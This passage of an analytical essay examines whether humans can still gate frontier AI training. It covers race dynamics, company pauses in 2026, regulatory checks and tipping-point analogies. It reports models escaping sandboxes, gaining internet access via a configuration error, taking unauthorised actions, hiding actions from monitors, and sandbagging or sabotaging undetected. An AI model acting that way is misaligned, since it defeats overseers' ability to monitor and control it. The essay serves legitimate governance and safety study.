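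Real control rods absorb neutrons and so lower k, whereas a waiting period leaves k unchanged and lengthens the time between generations. Delayed neutrons are a closer comparison. When uranium-235 splits, about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons appear seconds later than the rest, and reactor operators rely on that small fraction to keep changes slow enough to control. This works only while the prompt neutrons cannot sustain the reaction by themselves. If they can, the power multiplies too fast for anyone to react, however late the others arrive.

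The same limit applies to the wait. While waiting, a company can still get more research out of its existing models by running more copies, letting them work longer and building better scaffolds around them. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own models grew a hundredfold in six months, and no waiting period would have limited that growth. If such gains within one generation ever become self-sustaining, a delay between generations will not slow them. Long before that, they would make each step bigger, because a company that spends a 90-day wait finding better training methods can apply all of them to the next run.

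Much also depends on how a company decides which models advance the frontier and which work counts as safety research. For example, OpenAI's remedy for a model that forgot its instructions in long sessions made the model safer and presumably better at long research tasks too. And a company's rule binds only that company. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei's view that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a single 90-day wait could use up most of a lead. That may explain why he asks everyone for 60 to 90 days but has begun with 14 at Anthropic.

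### Does an approval still count as a gate?

An optimist can say that a person can refuse a model without understanding its design. Someone still has to commit the chips, and a run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra's, which used more than 100,000, is hard to start by accident. McCandlish reads METR's report as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. The decision to start a successor is also rare enough to deserve careful attention, and a legal wait would provide time for it. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 78 days, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. That is more than five times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted.

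A sceptic would say that people need a reason to refuse a training step, and those reasons increasingly come from the models. If AI designed the change, ran the experiment, wrote the tests and summarised the results, the person deciding whether to approve the change is judging it on evidence the AI produced. After the Hugging Face attack, even the outside investigators relied on AI agents to read much of the record. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about training tasks as false alarms before models led a quarter of the work.

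Refusing a model's choices also becomes harder to justify as the model gets better. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at AI research decisions 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. A manager who overrules such a model on a research question will usually be wrong, and will learn to defer. But the comparison covers only research judgment, not how often the model's choice is the safer one, and a manager who defers on research can easily come to defer on safety too.

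The volume of work is a simpler problem. Suppose a team's AI-written code contains 20 harmful flaws per generation, and reviewers have a 99 per cent chance of catching each one. They have an 82 per cent chance of catching all 20. If the team produces eight times as much code with the same proportion of flaws, the chance of catching all 160 falls to 20 per cent. That assumes reviewers stay just as careful, though a reviewer who once spent a tenth of the day on other people's code would now need to spend eight tenths of it.

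The two sides are partly describing different decisions. People can still decide whether to start a large run, use a new model to build the next one, or release it. These decisions are few, expensive and visible. But models are taking over the many small choices that determine what the run produces, and a person who approves the run accepts those choices all at once. In the simple model, people still control when the next generation begins but are becoming less able to tell what k is.

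Having an agency give the approval would not remove the difficulty. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan depends on the regulator but provides no check on the regulator's officials. An agency would also need evidence about k, which METR could estimate only within a wide range even with unusual access.

Human approval would be a stronger check if evaluators wrote tests that the developer's models had never seen and ran them on computers those models could not reach. A company can also test its reviewers by slipping proposals with known flaws into the queue and counting how many they refuse. If they refuse nearly all of them, the gate works for flaws that are about as hard to spot. If they let most through, their approval of the next training run does little more than delay it.

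## Do developers stop when a test says they should?

A reviewer who spots a flaw protects nobody if managers decide to go ahead anyway. A company that stops loses time, which its rivals can use to catch up or pull ahead. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, uses game theory to work out how cautious competing teams can be without falling behind.

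### A race in which safety costs speed

Several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, a number that measures its skill, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest team wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals the safety level it chose. If the AI is unsafe, everybody suffers a disaster.

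Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win with a level just under 0.4. Winning that way is worth about 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the follower cuts its safety and overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the follower has to go just under 0.2 to win. Both choices are then worth 0.2, and the follower gains nothing by overtaking. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. In general:

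highest affordable safety level = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Halving the lead to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster to 80 per cent, and a lead of 0.5 or more allows full safety. Extra teams raise the chance of disaster because they shrink the typical gap between the best team and the next. The table shows the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and the leader takes as much safety as its lead allows.

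| Number of teams | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 32% | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 45% | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 82% | 91% |

These percentages are not forecasts, because they assume a single race with one prize, a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, and teams that cannot make binding agreements. Real companies release many models, earn money even in second place, and answer to customers and governments. The teams in the example also know exactly how far apart they are. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge raises the risk, so the ability scores that companies now publish could intensify a race. But the teams cannot prove to their rivals how careful they are being, and outside evaluators could provide that proof for real companies.

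If the formula is right, the record should show that companies are willing to stop for about as long as their lead lasts, and that they drop promises that would delay them longer.

### Rules that make room for rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Those conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

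In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that the company replaced it with commitments to put safeguards in place, publish safety evaluations and explain how it is handling risks. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

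That condition is close to the formula, in which a team with no lead can take no safety precautions. The argument behind it is reasonable for one company that is more careful than the others. But every company can make the same argument about its rivals, and if two level companies each consider the other reckless, neither stops.

In June, Anthropic said a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). It warned that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a laboratory that continued could take the lead.

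### OpenAI's pause in August

Two months later, OpenAI paused without any such agreement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the pause, the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks, held its largest run until 28 August, and held some smaller experiments for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during the pause.

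OpenAI said the engineering work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not give a total cost for the pause, but estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. This overhead continues after the pause and applies to every run under the new rules. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and his colleagues told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

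Anthropic did not at first follow OpenAI in pausing training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Fortune (2026) links that pause to incidents at Anthropic itself, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Both companies stopped some training that summer, but for different reasons, and neither clearly copied the other.

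### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra tested OpenAI's rule for its highest level of danger, Critical. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, allowed further development only of models that scored below Critical after OpenAI accounted for its safeguards. The 2025 version instead requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm during both the development and release of a Critical model. The two rules may lead to the same result if the safeguards are good enough. But under the newer one, reaching the threshold means that more protection is required, and OpenAI judges whether that protection is sufficient.

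OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. The threshold had been theoretical until then, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. OpenAI began releasing the model, the first to cross the threshold, to customers on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

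OpenAI had evidence that its safeguards worked. When it tested whether the models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the situation behind the Hugging Face attack, using the hardest tasks from the same test and planting tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never tried.

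With a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent, someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one past the model. For that reason, OpenAI adds other safeguards, including restrictions on suspicious accounts and software that checks conversations for abuse. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the standard release refuses advanced work such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit.

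The result on planted targets also needs some caution, because models often recognise tests. On the day of the release, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, with written reasoning that was less likely to contain incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found these abilities mostly by instructing the model to use them, and its other tests suggested that Astra was less inclined than its predecessor to break rules. But when a model is better at hiding what it does, developers depend more on their alignment tests being right.

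The Michael Dukakis Institute, a Boston think tank, credits OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest. But it objects that OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold on its own scale and assessed the model itself. No outsider can say whether the same rating would apply to another developer's model.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate tasks, and Axios reports that the company admitted the limits would prevent some defensive work by agencies and businesses. Because a safer release is less useful to these customers, a company with close rivals has to worry about losing them.

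### September, and what Google did

On 20 September, OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it ended on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, got out of their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported that it had found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing.

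OpenAI decided by itself when it was safe to restart training, and announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

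On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns among the company's researchers, and reports that OpenAI wanted to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the decision came after internal safety tests and that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave the model as an example of one the company was holding back. OpenAI has since published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so holding one version back did not stop work on the series.

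Google kept releasing models in these weeks. It launched Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, according to iClarified's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*. On 30 September, the day before OpenAI restarted, it announced a new flagship, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. Google was still exercising some caution, since it restricted initial access to Argon. It must also have prepared the launch long before OpenAI paused, so the timing does not show that it was taking advantage of the pause.

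OpenAI also tightened its rules that autumn. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it halted GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration because each new level of AI ability can bring unexpected behaviour. By November it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It had also begun to train its frontier models without live internet access.

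### Anthropic's delay in November

No incident prompted Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, which Amodei announced on 30 November. He wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time, and had moved the start of pretraining from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

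Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. It gives no end date and quotes Amodei on "costly delays". Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make its models more capable to safety work. Models already on sale were unaffected.

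Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, given how close together the leading American companies are. If the closest rival is three months behind, the delay uses up about half the lead. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, but one day's trading is not enough to tell what investors thought of the delay itself.

Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would spend the delay on their later training. The question is fair, because the company already had three unreleased models by October, and later training can add a great deal. Another commenter replied that, after such a public statement, a sham would be so blatant that somebody would expose it. Moving 100 staff is harder to explain as a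 show, because it takes people away from the work that produces stronger models.

OpenAI did not match the delay that day. In an essay published a few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz. These measures would apply to the whole industry, and a company can support them without stopping any of its own work.

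### Stopping short, adding safeguards, or following a rival

The clearest cases of stopping short are Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which the companies kept from general release but could still use internally. Pauses in training also count as stopping, but capability tests were mostly not the reason for them. OpenAI's September pause followed an escape, and Anthropic chose its November delay in advance. A test contributed to the August pause, but only after an attack on another company.

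GPT-6 Astra is the clear example of a company crossing a threshold with added safeguards. OpenAI's response to the test delayed the model by weeks and reduced what it would do for most customers. Whether that was enough depends on the danger threshold, which nobody has measured. OpenAI cited its own safeguards to justify the release and did not invoke the clause about rivals.

No developer has announced that it crossed a threshold because others would. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a company under pressure can more easily weaken the threshold in advance. Both companies loosened their written promises in 2025 and early 2026, before the summer's incidents, and cited competitors as they did so. They tightened their practices after the incidents, when the consequences of a failure had become obvious. This is consistent with the race model, in which a team that fears disaster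 more, relative to losing, behaves like a team with lower enmity and can take more precautions.

### Can competition raise standards?

Amodei believes that companies can also compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited chose it for some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. Almost every time, he says, those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect.

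The race model can show how much this would matter. Suppose precautions slow a team down but also attract better staff and more customers, which recovers half the lost speed. In the two-team example, a lead of 0.2 would then allow a safety level of 0.8 rather than 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 per cent. The effect could therefore be large if precautions recover that much speed.

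Embedded evaluators are the best evidence that developers stop when a test shows they should. Anthropic promised them employee-like access in September, and OpenAI soon did the same. The companies' pauses are weaker evidence because each company had its own incidents to respond to.

Amodei concedes that although the race to the top works best for the leading company, being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz gives this problem more weight, arguing that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages others to run both races. He considers the top that Anthropic is aiming for "still woefully inadequate", and points out that a company can set a good example from second place. He also has a small worry about the hiring story. Candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, and other companies would then overestimate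 how much it matters. If so, competition would reward visible precautions over effective ones.

Stopping altogether is a harder choice for a company than delaying. RogerDearnaley, commenting on the announcement, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with an example. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic moves fast, and 60 per cent when somebody less careful does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The example leaves out the chance that others would also stop. Suppose a stop by everyone raised the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent. Stopping would then be the better choice if Anthropic thought the others more than about 57 per cent likely to follow, because 0.57 × 95 + 0.43 × 60 is about 80.

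Participants in an earlier forum discussion, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, disagreed about how likely that is. One thought a pause six months earlier would have made nobody safer. Another expected a pause to have a better chance later, when more researchers at other companies were worried, and noted that the decision on Mythos had rested on specific, easily understood concerns. By that reasoning, a test with a clear result helps a company both to stop and to persuade its rivals to stop.

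### Gates that the companies do not hold

Developers have made every decision so far themselves, so several proposals would put an outsider in charge of a gate. Only some would let the outsider stop the developer.

Embedded evaluators can't make a developer stop. In the plan Amodei set out, they report incidents and check that a company keeps its safety commitments. Publishing bad news can put pressure on managers, but managers still decide whether to stop. Mowshowitz attributes the gaps in the evaluators' access partly to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property.

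The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September is also voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The signatories promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A director on the committee could object to a training run, but no official can order the company to stop one.

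State laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 has publication rules and requires companies to report serious incidents, and a court can fine a company that doesn't comply. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Mowshowitz doubts that such documents reveal much, because Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a different one as its real policy. He expects that a company could game a required risk report without much difficulty if it wanted to.

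The European Commission has stronger powers. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse, up to a maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers can keep a model off the European market. The Act also covers risks that arise during development, so the Commission could demand better safeguards during training. But the Act gives it no explicit power to halt a run, and a company outside Europe could carry on training for customers elsewhere.

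OpenAI has one partial outside check. When Delaware's attorney general approved the company's restructuring in October 2025, she ensured that the Safety and Security Committee of its non-profit foundation could halt a release, even one the company's thresholds would allow.

| Gate | Can it halt a training run? | Can it halt a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | No, but they can report | No, but they can report |
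| White House accord | No | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | No |
| European Commission | Not explicitly | Yes, within the EU |
| OpenAI's foundation committee | Not explicitly | Yes, for OpenAI |
| Amodei's proposed law | Yes | Yes |

Only Amodei's proposal to block models at set thresholds would clearly let an outsider stop a training run, and it is not law. He wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but asks who would audit the companies' evidence and what would happen if it were inadequate.

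A block on training would also have to work without a finished model to test. A regulator could refuse permission beforehand, based on smaller runs, or test saved copies during training and stop the run partway. But forecasts of ability are poor, and tests of half-trained models can understate it. Either approach also requires the regulator to know about the run. Anthropic warned in June that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, so a regulator would probably need to monitor chips as well as companies.

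## Are natural thresholds less governed by human choice than AI's?

People usually help push a lake towards its threshold, which weakens the optimists' contrast between a drifting lake and a developer who chooses each training run. Under natural conditions, a lake generally takes centuries to become rich in nutrients, according to *Eutrophication in Poyang Lake (Eastern China) over the Last 300 Years*. Farms and towns enriched many shallow lakes within decades. Weather and runoff also change the nutrient load in the short term, but *Instability of Water Quality of a Shallow, Polymictic, Flow-Through Lake* links most fluctuations to human pressure. People can measure and reduce the load.

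### How a managed lake can still turn murky

A shallow lake stays clear largely because its underwater plants hold the sediment in place, take up nutrients and shelter zooplankton, the tiny animals that eat algae. According to Scheffer's *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (2001), when the plants are gone, waves and fish stir up the mud, and fish eat most of the zooplankton. Algae and mud then block the light new plants need, so the murky state maintains itself just as the clear one does.

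Kuiper, van Altena and colleagues (2015), in *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes*, estimated how much phosphorus it takes to turn a temperate shallow lake from clear to murky, or back again. They used a computer model calibrated on more than 40 lakes and ran it for 20 simulated years at each phosphorus load. A lake that started clear stayed clear until the load reached 3.7 milligrams per square metre per day, but one that started murky didn't clear until the load fell to 1.3. For a lake of one square kilometre, that is about 1,350 and 475 kilograms a year. A manager who went slightly over the upper limit would have to cut the load by about 65 per cent to get the clear water back.

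Suppose a local council approves new farms and housing estates one at a time and tests the water after each, usually for chlorophyll-a, the green pigment that shows how much algae it contains. In the simulation, chlorophyll-a hardly changed while the lake was clear, so the council would see a good result after every approval except the last. The lake would still tip even though the council had a gate at every step and full control of the load.

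The council could also tip the lake without adding any phosphorus. Between the two limits, a strong disturbance can push a clear lake into the murky state. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* gives the example of managers cutting back the underwater plants.

Some ecologists doubt that shallow lakes usually have such thresholds. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, analysed 902 lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. Averaging several years of data brought the lakes closer to a single line relating nutrients to chlorophyll-a, whereas two stable states should have separated them into a clear group and a murky one. In the 99 lakes with five years of data, nutrients explained 84 per cent of the variation in the five-year averages, compared with 71 per cent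 in single years.

Davidson and colleagues' analysis does not rule out thresholds in particular lakes. Their tests gave much the same result for simulated lakes that only occasionally flipped into an unstable second state as for lakes with no second state. But if they are right about most lakes, managers could predict water quality from the nutrient load they allow, which would make lakes a good example of human control rather than of a tipping point.

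Greenhouse gas emissions also come from human decisions, although nobody decides the total. A company chooses to build each power station, and usually an authority approves it. Fang and colleagues report that warming above 1.5°C could trigger several connected tipping events, such as melting ice in Greenland disrupting the Atlantic currents that carry heat north. Even a government that controlled all the world's emissions could not be sure of the outcome. Nathaniel and colleagues examined ten runs of a NASA climate model under the same emissions scenario, and the Atlantic circulation stayed relatively strong in eight and became much weaker in two.

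### What really differs

Human choices move the control parameter in all these cases. AI differs more in what people can do after they cause a change and before it affects them.

| | Shallow lake | Climate | New AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves the control parameter | Landowners, towns and water authorities | Nearly everyone | A few companies |
| Delay before people can see the effect | Often years | Often decades | Days or months for the model's abilities, possibly years for its effects on society |
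| Can people test a copy first? | Only in simulation | Only in simulation | Yes, the actual model |
| Can people withhold a bad result? | No | No | Usually, unless harm occurs during training or testing |
| Knowledge of the mechanism | Equations fitted to real lakes, with some dispute about thresholds | Physical equations and records of past shifts | Trends in ability, but no theory of where danger begins |

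A delay in noticing a change causes overshoot. If the phosphorus load in the example rises by 0.1 a year and nobody notices the murky water for five years, the load has reached 4.2 by the time anyone acts. An AI developer who tests before release avoids much of that delay.

The developer's copy is also more exact than the ecologist's. *Predicting ecosystem state changes in shallow lakes using an aquatic ecosystem model* explains that managers use lake models to estimate what a measure would achieve. These models only approximate the real lake, but they include the fish, plants and sediment that cause it to tip. A test of an AI model uses the real model but leaves out the institutions that may come to depend on it.

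An ecologist may have an estimate of the threshold, such as 3.7 milligrams, but cannot undo the murkiness, whereas a developer can usually hold back a model but has no such estimate. A developer who also had an estimate would be in a much stronger position than either.

### When no single model is the step

Withholding a dangerous model helps only if the danger comes from the model itself. Some researchers think society could cross a threshold through the way it uses AI, without any one training run causing it.

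Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. On the decisive route, an abrupt event causes the catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken the systems that society depends on, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

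Her example of the accumulative route is set in an imagined 2040. Manipulation, insecure household devices, surveillance and mass unemployment have already weakened governments and markets when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack.

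In the fold equation, the earlier damage lowers the hill between the two valleys, so a once-harmless shock can push the system over it. A developer might find out before release that a model is good at hacking, but no test of the model measures how much weaker society has become since the last one.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could be disempowered without a triggering event or a hostile AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers receive about 60 per cent of its income. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI takes over most of this work, institutions can keep running with less reason to serve the public. The paper's closest existing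 example is states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes.

This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI make decisions faster. A country that keeps people in charge of its economy or defence may fall behind its rivals. Young people have less reason to learn to do work that AI will soon do, so fewer people will be able to take it back later.

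Suppose 1,000 organisations each consider giving AI a task that people now do. Each would save 3 units of money, but each handover causes society a loss of human influence worth 5 units, spread evenly over all the organisations. An organisation that hands over the task therefore saves 3 units and bears only 0.005 units of the resulting loss, so it goes ahead. If all 1,000 do the same, each saves 3 units but loses 5, which leaves every organisation 2 units worse off even though each board's decision was reasonable.

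A regulator who counted all the harm would refuse these handovers. But suppose the first 600 do no harm, because enough people remain in other jobs that institutions still depend on them. The regulator would then be right to approve each of the 600 on its own merits. The harm would begin with the next approval, and undoing that harm might mean withdrawing many of the earlier approvals.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one institution may not be able to correct another. If governments tax AI companies and support people who have lost their jobs, they solve an economic problem but create a political one, because people then depend on the state for income while the state depends less on their work and taxes.

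*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about where to act. It classes gradual loss of control as a risk without a single responsible agent or defining event, so much of the work has to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Gates on training still help, since nobody can adopt a model that its developer withholds, but organisations could keep handing work to the models already on sale even if every company stopped training.

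### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios treat people as onlookers. He thinks the scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička adds that the people who now fear losing their jobs are often highly skilled, which may help them organise.

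He also expects adoption to proceed at different speeds, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions. Europe's worker protections might absorb some of the shock. Uneven adoption makes the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe less likely, because a failure in one place would give people elsewhere a warning. But Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that hold back to lose economic power to those that do not, so the cautious countries might speed up.

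Adoption can also be slow, and an organisation can often reverse it by hiring people again. This objection is strong in the early stages, when the workers, their skills and the old procedures still exist, but reversal becomes harder as they disappear. Jedlička's account of lock-in supports this point, although he is criticising the disempowerment argument. Technologies persist because people have spent money on them, organised their work around them and need to coordinate with others who use them. The United States had more than 20 incompatible railway gauges before its civil war. The war helped make one of them the standard, and few railways would have had reason to choose another afterwards.

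Because of lock-in, the most important threshold might be the one for reversal. Society could come to depend on AI gradually and still find that going back takes far more effort than moving forward did. The simulated lake has the same asymmetry, since it turns murky at 3.7 but does not clear until 1.3.

Resistance does not guarantee a smooth outcome either. Jedlička describes a possible "social singularity", in which people's expectation of powerful AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. The reaction could stop a dangerous technology or start a violent conflict. He also allows that disempowerment might proceed quietly for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts it. His criticism makes gradual disempowerment less certain but adds another possible threshold.

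A more basic objection is that nobody has measured the threshold the accumulative argument depends on. Kasirzadeh leaves the value of her critical thresholds for other work, and Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds in their three systems as a question for research. Kasirzadeh answers the charge that her model is too complex to be useful by saying that the complexity is realistic and governments should build systems to monitor it. Her answer is a reason to collect data, but it does not show that a threshold exists. Davidson and colleagues could test for thresholds by comparing 902 lakes, while researchers studying global society have only one case.

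Even a good survey might not find a social threshold. Jedlička points to work on collective behaviour by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose 1978 model applies easily to the adoption of AI. Suppose there are 100 organisations. The first adopts AI whatever the others do, the second adopts once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on. All 100 end up adopting. If only the second organisation were different, and waited for two others instead of one, adoption would stop after the first. A survey taken beforehand would find almost no difference between the group where all 100 will adopt AI and the group where only one will.

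### When adoption is faster than adjustment

A society might be able to absorb a given level of AI over 20 years but not over three. In the simplified model of the Atlantic circulation that Nathaniel and colleagues used, some runs tipped and others did not, although they differed only in how fast they followed the same pattern of added fresh water.

The equation for tipping by speed, dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, shows what this could mean for institutions. Take μ = 1 and let λ, the amount of work that AI does, rise at a steady speed v. Let y = x + λ, which measures the state of institutions relative to a resting point that moves as AI spreads. Then

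dy/dt = y² − 1 + v

If adoption stops (v = 0), institutions settle at y = −1. If it continues at a speed below 1, they settle at y = −√(1 − v), a fixed distance behind that point. The distance is 0.5 at a speed of 0.75 and 0.9 at a speed of 0.99. Above a speed of 1, there is no resting point, and the gap grows without limit.

In a real society, the gap might consist of workers who have not yet retrained and laws that nobody has written. It could make itself wider if unemployment reduced the taxes that would pay for retraining. Nobody has shown that institutions follow this equation, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar problem in culture. People gradually learn to recognise new forms of manipulation, such as spam, but AI could produce new forms faster than people can learn. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, too, automation happens too fast for workers to move into other jobs.

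If speed is the danger, a pause can help even when tests find nothing wrong, because it gives institutions time to catch up. That supports OpenAI's early argument for a gradual transition and Amodei's proposed waits between generations of models. But developers control only when a model goes on sale, not how quickly others adopt it. A company that holds back several models and then releases a much better one may also cause a larger rush than a series of small releases would.

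### What would a warning look like?

A lake near a fold recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which is the classical warning sign. The social equivalent might be that employment takes longer to recover after each recession, or trust in government after each scandal. To detect such a trend, researchers would need many similar shocks and consistent records, while everything else about society stayed roughly the same. If AI changes the economy within a few years, there will be too few recessions to reveal the trend.

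These signals would also miss a society that tipped because change came too fast. To detect this kind of tipping, Nathaniel and colleagues compare a system's state with the moving point at which it would settle. Doing the same for society would require a record of AI adoption and an estimate of how institutions would look once they had fully adjusted to it. The estimate is much harder to obtain.

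Kulveit and colleagues suggest things to measure now, including AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the proportion of popular culture that people still create. Like a record of phosphorus load, these figures would show how far the control parameter had moved, but not how close it was to a threshold. Neither their paper nor Kasirzadeh's offers a tested warning signal, and Kasirzadeh calls the search for one an open question.

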